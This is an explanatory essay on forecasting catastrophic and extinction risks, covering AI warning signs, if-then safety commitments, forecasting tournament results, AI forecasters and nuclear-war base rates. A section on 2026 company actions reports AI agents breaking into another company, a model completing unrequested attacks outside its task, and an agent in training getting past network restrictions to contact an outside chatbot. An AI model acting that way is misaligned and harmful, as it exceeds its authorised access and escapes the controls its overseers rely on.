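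Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the questions by how much they expected each answer to change their estimate of the risk of extinction. The new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

The top-ranked question for 2030 is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the superforecasters said this would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 13.4. Their average estimate was 0.25%, so a typical member might raise theirs to about 3.4%.

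Bayes' rule shows what this implies. If E is extinction and S is the sign, then

P(E | S) = P(E) × P(S | E) ÷ P(S).

For the estimate to rise 13.4-fold, the sign must be 13.4 times as likely in futures that end in extinction as it is overall. Suppose it has a 2% chance of appearing by 2030. It must then appear in 26.8% of the futures that end in extinction. If 2030 passes without it, the estimate becomes

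0.25% × (1 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.19%.

A forecaster with these beliefs will probably become slightly less worried by 2030, but has a small chance of becoming much more worried. Not seeing the sign by then isn't very reassuring, because it doesn't appear in 73% of the futures that end in extinction. The rule also limits how common a strong warning can be. P(S | E) can't exceed 100%, so a sign that multiplies the estimated risk by 13.4 has at most a 7.5% chance of appearing.

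The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would be expected to remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and a yes would come only after many people had died. The most informative signs of a catastrophe may tend to appear late, when there is less time to act on them.

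The raters also disagreed about what would count as a warning. For every question, at least one rater thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. To check their screening process, McCaslin and colleagues kept a few questions that had done badly in it, and one of these ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. With so few raters, the rankings could easily change. The method seems better at finding questions worth watching than at proving that a list of them is complete.

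### Watching every week

Nobody will have thought to list some of the signs. The forecasting organisation Sentinel searches for these continuously. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by Sentinel's head or a colleague, describes how the organisation checks millions of news items, tens of thousands of Reddit forums and hundreds of Twitter accounts each week for signs of large-scale catastrophes. Its forecasters also estimate the probabilities of the top risks every week.

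The essay's author thinks good geopolitical forecasts may reach only a few years ahead, and forecasts about AI much less far. The author did not foresee that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin would send his forces towards Moscow in 2023, or that he would then turn back, and concludes that societies should invest in responding quickly to emergencies they haven't seen before. Attackers may also choose whichever weapon others have prepared for least, which makes any fixed list of threats less reliable.

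Continuous monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose one kind of catastrophe begins once every 50 years, or about one week in 2,600. If monitoring raises a false alarm in just 1% of weeks, there will be about 26 false alarms for every real catastrophe. If every alarm triggered an expensive response, the policy would soon lose support.

One remedy is to respond in stages. The essay suggests that funders promise money in advance, to be released as a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% and 75%. A funder who doubts that AI will ever enable a cyberattack costing a billion dollars could still promise $100 million if it does, and would keep the money otherwise. But the essay warns that people can use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing sympathetic forecasters, and they would have more reason to do so if money depended on the result.

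### Promises to act on a test result

A promise can also depend on the result of a test, an approach described in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted the approach. An AI developer names a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. It then decides how to test for the capability and which safeguards a model with that capability would need. If a model has the capability and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

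People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree to adopt safeguards once a test shows that it has. Someone who expects it next year wants the safeguards soon, and someone who expects it in 2060 thinks the promise will require almost nothing until then.

The developer still has to predict some things. It must identify the hazard, judge how much harm the capability could do, and estimate whether the safeguards would work. It also needs a test that detects the capability before anyone can misuse it.

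The promise to delay removes most of the need to forecast timing. If safeguards take a year to build and the developer is willing to wait, it can start building them when the test comes back positive. A developer that won't wait has to start earlier, so it has to forecast when it will need them. A delay helps only until a competitor builds a model with the same capability.

### What the companies did in 2026

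In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the exception applies when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The decision to pause also now depends on a judgement about rivals, which is harder to check than a test of the company's own model.

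OpenAI's thresholds did lead to action. Its Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities, with "Critical" above "High". In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

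On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

This is close to what Karnofsky described, because the company found a dangerous capability and restricted access to it. It is harder to say whether the restrictions are strong enough. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. That version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. A lot therefore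 depends on the filters working and on nobody stealing the unfiltered model.

OpenAI also stopped work after things went wrong. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training in August. In September an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

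A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

So a company may be willing to pause even under commercial pressure. But "when we are confident" is much vaguer than a test outsiders could check. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord that calls for external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company could still change its commitments, as Anthropic did in February.

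### Warning time and response time

Early warning can prevent a catastrophe only if

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to respond.

OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI declared Astra Critical about seven months later, in September. A defence that took a year to build would still have been unfinished by then if work on it had started only after the first announcement.

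People can improve their chances of preventing a disaster without forecasting further ahead. Suppose a warning sign is equally likely to appear at any point in the 24 months before a disaster. Developers test for it every six months, so they notice it three months after it appears, on average, and a response takes nine months. They have a 50% chance of finishing in time. Testing every month would raise this to about 60%. If they still tested every six months but prepared enough in advance to cut the response to three months, they would have a 75% chance.

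Preparing a response costs money before any warning sign has appeared, so someone has to decide which responses are worth preparing. For some hazards, such as a fast-spreading engineered virus, the warning may leave too little time to build anything new, and doctors would have to rely on the vaccines, masks and hospitals they already had.

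## How accurate forecasts of distant and rare events have been

Anyone deciding which defences to prepare has to judge which disasters are likely, often years before a warning could arrive. Researchers have been scoring forecasts of politics and economics since the 1980s. Their results show fairly clearly how well people can forecast a year ahead, but much less about how well they can forecast over decades.

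### From one year to twenty-five

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked 284 political experts for probabilities over about two decades and compared their forecasts with what happened. As a group, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained most events with one big theory.

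His later tournaments for American intelligence agencies were more encouraging, because superforecasters kept beating everyone else. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is only about 1% of the time between 2022, when the XPT took place, and 2100.

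In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change within 5, 10 or 25 years. These things change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast far ahead than elections or wars. He and three colleagues reported the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as the time horizon lengthened.

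So expertise can improve forecasts over decades, at least on some subjects. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, perhaps because a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants. But very few countries built a bomb in those 25 years, so a handful of cases could have decided the result.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide far more data. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million contracts on events hours to years away and finds that the events happened about as often as the prices implied. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the researchers found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas.

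Good overall calibration can hide such errors. Suppose political events priced at 10% happen 15% of the time, and sporting events priced at 10% happen 5% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the market looks perfectly calibrated at that price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling different subjects can conceal large differences in this way. Betting markets also tend to overprice unlikely outcomes (favourite-longshot bias), which suggests that their prices would be a poor guide to the probability of a rare disaster.

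### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the XPT directly forecast the risks of catastrophe and extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but it also lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions, so the 2025 count must be right.

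Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next they moved to mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions with near-term answers and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

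The table gives the median estimates for 2100. "Catastrophe" uses the 10% threshold described earlier, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The domain experts for each hazard are only those who specialised in it, so the experts' AI figures come from about 30 people.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
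| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and from natural ones at 0.0018%. They discussed these estimates less than others because the organisers asked the pathogen questions only in a survey after the tournament. The institute's funders had worried that the questions might spread dangerous ideas.

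The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe, but about seven times theirs for nuclear extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely it thought a nuclear catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone, which is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Much of the disagreement about nuclear extinction is therefore about what would happen after the war, which nobody has any experience of.

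The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.5%, half their median for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have allowed for hazards that weren't listed. Still, the gap suggests that people's estimates of such small probabilities depend on whether they consider the causes together or one at a time.

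A few participants gave a probability of exactly zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counts 5 of 157 for extinction from any cause and 10 of 161 for nuclear war. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so it's hard to believe these participants meant it literally.

### Four months of argument

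Few participants changed their minds. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People may do this more when they know that nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

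The participants' failure to converge may have been reasonable. Those most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. Two perfectly rational people who start with different views of 2100 but expect the same things to happen by 2025 have little reason to move towards each other until they find evidence on which their expectations differ.

Some of the causes were practical. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* remembered hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback. One had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and wanted to set up calls to find out where people really disagreed.

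The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The median forecasts therefore come from people willing to spend months arguing about extinction, and typical AI researchers or biologists might give quite different answers.

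### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the small differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

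Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

This reflects less badly on the forecasts than it seems to, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no change would work well in most years, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for a pandemic.

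The least accurate forecasts were about AI. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
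|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. They may have been better informed about AI, or just more optimistic about technology in general.

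The four AI results favour the experts, but they are not independent, because rapid improvement in AI models lay behind all of them. If they were independent, dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they count as only one independent result, the odds are about 3 to 1.

Even the higher figure would only show that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap therefore remains when both groups assume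 such AI will arrive, because they also disagree about whether it would kill everyone, which benchmark scores can't settle.

The olympiad result may also exaggerate how badly the forecasters did. Forecasters were asked when AI would win gold. That question could have stayed open for decades, and it was among the first to be settled because the event came early. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and five have happened by 2025. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will see five events, all of which happened, and conclude that 10% was far too low.

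*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect with 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events on Metaculus. Including 35 events that had happened ahead of schedule raised the average frequency of yes outcomes by 1.47 percentage points. But the three test-score questions had fixed dates, so this bias can't explain why forecasters also underestimated AI on them.

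### Choosing whom to trust

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Many people had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whom to believe about the long-range questions, but these results give no reason to side with either the participants who thought extinction likely or those who thought it unlikely.

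A policymaker who gave more weight to the better forecasters would therefore end up with much the same range of estimates. Someone who already favours one group can't cite its accuracy on the 38 questions as a reason for others to agree.

Skill at short-range forecasting may still matter for forecasts about 2100. Accurate forecasters disagreed about 2100 as much as inaccurate ones did, and nobody yet knows which of them were right. The test could also have missed a real but modest link between skill and beliefs. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant, and scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and beliefs would typically show up as about 0.15.

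Other ways of choosing which forecasters to trust give conflicting results. The participants who were best at predicting each other's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. But a reader of the institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that some forecasters with excellent records elsewhere, such as the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. People can therefore choose a record that supports what they already think.

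### Percentages or odds

The organisers also surveyed the public, whose answers depended heavily on how they were asked for a probability. People who gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the chance of extinction from AI lower than people who gave percentages by a factor of almost a million. That gap is far larger than any disagreement between superforecasters and experts.

People asked for a percentage probably tend to pick a number between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of rare events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that examples of very unlikely events had more effect than the odds format.

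An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because most experts had already formed views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. Another reader supposed that using odds would lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000. Their median estimates for extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

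The experiment is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask the public for a percentage chance of extinction, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between risks. If asking for odds instead lowered all of a person's estimates by the same factor, that person would still rank the hazards in the same order. It would take another experiment to find out whether the factor is the same for every hazard.

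### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become very good at short-range forecasting. Researchers used to test them mostly on events that had already happened, but information about the outcome can leak into such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this risk as a reason to distrust earlier claims that AI systems had matched superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by regularly generating new questions about the future.

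Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from databases, such as share prices or economic statistics, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI scored slightly better than superforecasters on the market questions.

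Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison was becoming less reliable as it aged, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

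Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

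The benchmark's own basic models did especially badly without help. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price. (The leading systems can search for information and may rely on the price much less.)

Other contests have more recent human forecasts. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The best AI systems now seem about level with the best people on questions like these.

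Questions about extinction are very different from the ForecastBench questions with known answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that these are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders already regarded them as nearly settled. A system can do well on such questions by finding the latest news and looking up how often similar things happen, but for an unprecedented catastrophe there may be no news and no similar events to count.

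AI systems may also be weaker at the forecasts that matter most for prevention. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Forecasts of a policy's effects are also hard to check, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. The institute has started testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect.

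Few people would have the patience to answer the 1,100 or so rare-event questions needed to catch a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%, but an AI system could easily answer them all. If it turned out to be well calibrated for events with a one in 1,000 chance, that would be better evidence about forecasts of rare events than anyone has now, though the test would still cover only kinds of events that have happened before.

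### What the 2030 questions could show

The next large set of XPT questions, on AI, the climate, nuclear weapons and epidemics, will resolve in 2030. For example, both groups of forecasters expected about two international health emergencies by then, each with at least 10,000 deaths.

These answers will show how accurately people forecast events about eight years ahead, and whether those who did well on the early questions kept doing well. If they did, it would be more reasonable to use short-range tournaments to choose forecasters for medium-range problems. The organisers can then also recheck whether accurate forecasters tend to give high or low estimates of extinction risk.

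One question that could help show which group was more accurate is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). It would take 36 independent results of the second kind to reach odds of 20 to 1. The question can be settled before 2030 only if he affirms it, so any early result would favour the experts.

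The absence of a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence about which group is right. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%. If none happens, the odds favouring the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' rise by a factor of about 1.003. Both groups thought a catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely, and they disagreed mostly about the risk in the seventy years after that.

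## Nuclear war: estimating a probability without a record of cases

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so anyone estimating the chance of nuclear war next year has 81 years of evidence and no cases to count. Dividing zero wars by 81 years gives a risk of zero, which is hard to believe when nine countries have nuclear weapons.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem in the eighteenth century. His rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without:

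yearly probability = (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2) = 1 ÷ 83 ≈ 1.2%.

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point, which amounts to adding half an event and half a year without one. This gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or about 0.6%.

Statisticians can also use the 81 years without nuclear use to set an upper bound on the annual risk. If the risk were about 3.7% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use would be only about 5%, so 3.7% is the 95% upper bound. The record can't provide a lower bound above zero, because it is also what we would see if nuclear war were impossible.

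The choice between the two rules matters more over longer periods. Laplace's rule implies about a 19% chance of at least one wartime use between 2027 and 2045, and Jeffreys's about 10%.

### Why the starting assumption matters so much

Both rules imply that at the end of 1945, before any quiet years, the chance of nuclear use in the next year was 50%, which few people would choose as a starting estimate. The table shows the estimates forecasters would reach if they started with other imaginary records.

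| Imaginary record | Yearly risk at the start | Yearly risk after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 war in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% |
| Half a war in 1 year (Jeffreys) | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 war in 10 years | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 war in 100 years | 1% | 0.55% |
| 1 war in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.09% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 5% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 1.6%. That chance would be 44% at a yearly risk of 1%, 92% at 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it barely helps in choosing between 0.1% and 0.01%. A forecaster who starts at 10% has to lower the estimate a lot, while one who starts at 0.1% hardly changes it.

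The estimate also depends on the year in which the count begins. Including 1945 adds one case and doubles Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. A good reason to leave that year out is that only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate with one, but this is a judgement about how wars start and can't be derived from the count. Both rules also treat every year as equally dangerous, although few historians would say that 1962 and 1995 were.

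### Counting near misses

Events that almost led to war might provide more evidence. In 1960, American early-warning equipment indicated with 99.9% certainty that Soviet missiles were on their way. After no other warning system raised an alarm, officers worked out that the equipment had detected the rising Moon.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. A simple estimate from such a list is

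yearly probability ≈ near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war.

Sixty incidents in the 73 years between 1945 and the paper's publication average about 0.8 a year. The yearly risk of nuclear war was therefore about 0.8% if each incident had a 1% chance of becoming one, and about 8% if the chance was 10%.

We have to guess the chance that each incident would have led to war, though the absence of war limits how high that guess can plausibly be. If each of the 60 incidents had a 10% chance of leading to war, all of them would have ended peacefully only 0.2% of the time. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone who would have given many near misses about a 25% chance each, but who began to doubt her estimates when she noticed that these chances add up. At 25% each, just ten incidents would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one war.

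A forecaster could instead apply Laplace's rule to the incidents. Zero wars in 60 near misses gives 1 ÷ 62, or 1.6% per incident, and so a yearly risk of about 1.3%. But the rule gives the same 1.3% for 73 years without a nuclear war, with no information about near misses. A longer list raises the number of incidents per year and lowers the risk per incident by almost the same proportion, so listing 600 incidents would barely change the answer.

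Counting near misses therefore helps only if we have separate evidence about how close each one came to war, and people can interpret that evidence in opposite ways. A pessimist can call the 1960 alarm a lucky escape, while an optimist can say that officers checked the other systems as they should have.

### Fault trees

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear power stations, which rarely have serious accidents. They break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies report that the US Congress ordered, explains two ways of doing this. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, the analyst starts with an event such as a missile alarm and works forwards through everything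 that could follow.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used fault trees to analyse the risk that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch nuclear weapons in response. They modelled events such as false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random but at a steady average rate.

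A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, 5% of them happen during an international crisis, officers fail to explain 10% of those in time, and a leader responds to 10% of the unexplained ones by launching missiles. The yearly risk is then

2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If each of the last three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%.

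Even the rate of false alarms is uncertain. Barrett and colleagues found limited public data and cite yearly American counts for 1977 to 1983. They assume that warning systems and launch procedures have stayed in use since about 1975. The other inputs are closer to guesses, since there is hardly any evidence about how a president would respond to an alarm that officers couldn't explain. The steps also affect each other, because during a crisis officers may be more willing to believe an alarm and leaders more willing to act on it.

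The 81 years without nuclear war provide a check on such models. Published estimates of the yearly risk go as high as 7%, but at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would be about 0.3%.

False alarms are also only one way a nuclear war could start. The National Academies name seven classes of scenario, including a deliberate first strike, the escalation of a conventional war and an unauthorised launch, and warn that the list isn't complete. The model by Baum and colleagues covers 14 scenarios, according to GCRI, the institute that published it. Baum and colleagues don't calculate a probability because that would take more detailed analysis than one paper could provide. Leaving out a scenario makes the total probability too low by an unknown amount.

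Martin Hellman, an American engineer who has long campaigned for this kind of analysis, argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that even an estimate of the right order of magnitude could improve the debate, because the range of possible failure rates is so wide. He is right if the method can narrow that range, but it may not with inputs as uncertain as those in the example above.

Even without a reliable total, a fault tree can help people compare precautions, which is partly why Barrett and colleagues built theirs.

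### Do survivors see a misleading record?

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers. Their examples are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but other writers have applied the argument to the Cold War.

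Suppose a catastrophe has probability P over some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q).

If P is 50% and Q is 1%, only about 1% of surviving histories contain the catastrophe. Someone who took that 1% as the catastrophe's true frequency would underestimate the risk fiftyfold.

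In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that people could never discover such a catastrophe in their past, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record in the way survivorship bias would.

Russian roulette shows why survival can still be evidence. Suppose a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have bullets in three of its six chambers. Someone pulls the trigger five times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. They couldn't have observed any other result, but they should be about 97% sure that the revolver is empty, because survival is 32 times as likely if it is.

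*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* works through a similar case in which the Cold War was equally likely to have been very dangerous, with a 90% chance of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 10% chance. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives, or should also favour theories on which more people exist. On either approach, someone alive afterwards should think the safe version nine times as likely as the dangerous one.

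The objection seems right in simple cases like these. A selection effect could return in a universe with many similar planets if people compared themselves only with other survivors, but leaving out everyone who lived before the danger is hard to justify.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. If the probability of a nuclear war is 50% and 90% of observers' histories continue after one, then 47% of surviving histories contain a war. The lack of a war in ours would therefore be evidence under either view. Selection could hide many wars from us only if nuclear wars usually killed nearly everyone.

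### What forecasters thought in 2024

Because there is so little to count, researchers have also asked people to estimate the probability. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents that kill over 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2045, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of the public 10%.

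The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. Eight forecasters with excellent records had disagreed even more in March 2022, when they estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

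Williams and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if various events happened by 2030. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people would roughly triple the risk, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply it by 2.3. But the median expert gave the fighting only a 5% chance of happening and the invasion a 25% chance.

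Combining these medians shows which event is more worth watching:

| Event by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe by 2045 if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 11.5% | 2.8% |

Peace in the Taiwan Strait until 2030 would be much more reassuring than peace between Russia and the United States, because the experts already expected the latter. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough.

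Participants disagreed even about the direction of some effects. About half of experts thought an accidental nuclear explosion would raise the risk of catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into action. This disagreement is another reason it is hard to turn a list of accidents into a probability of war.

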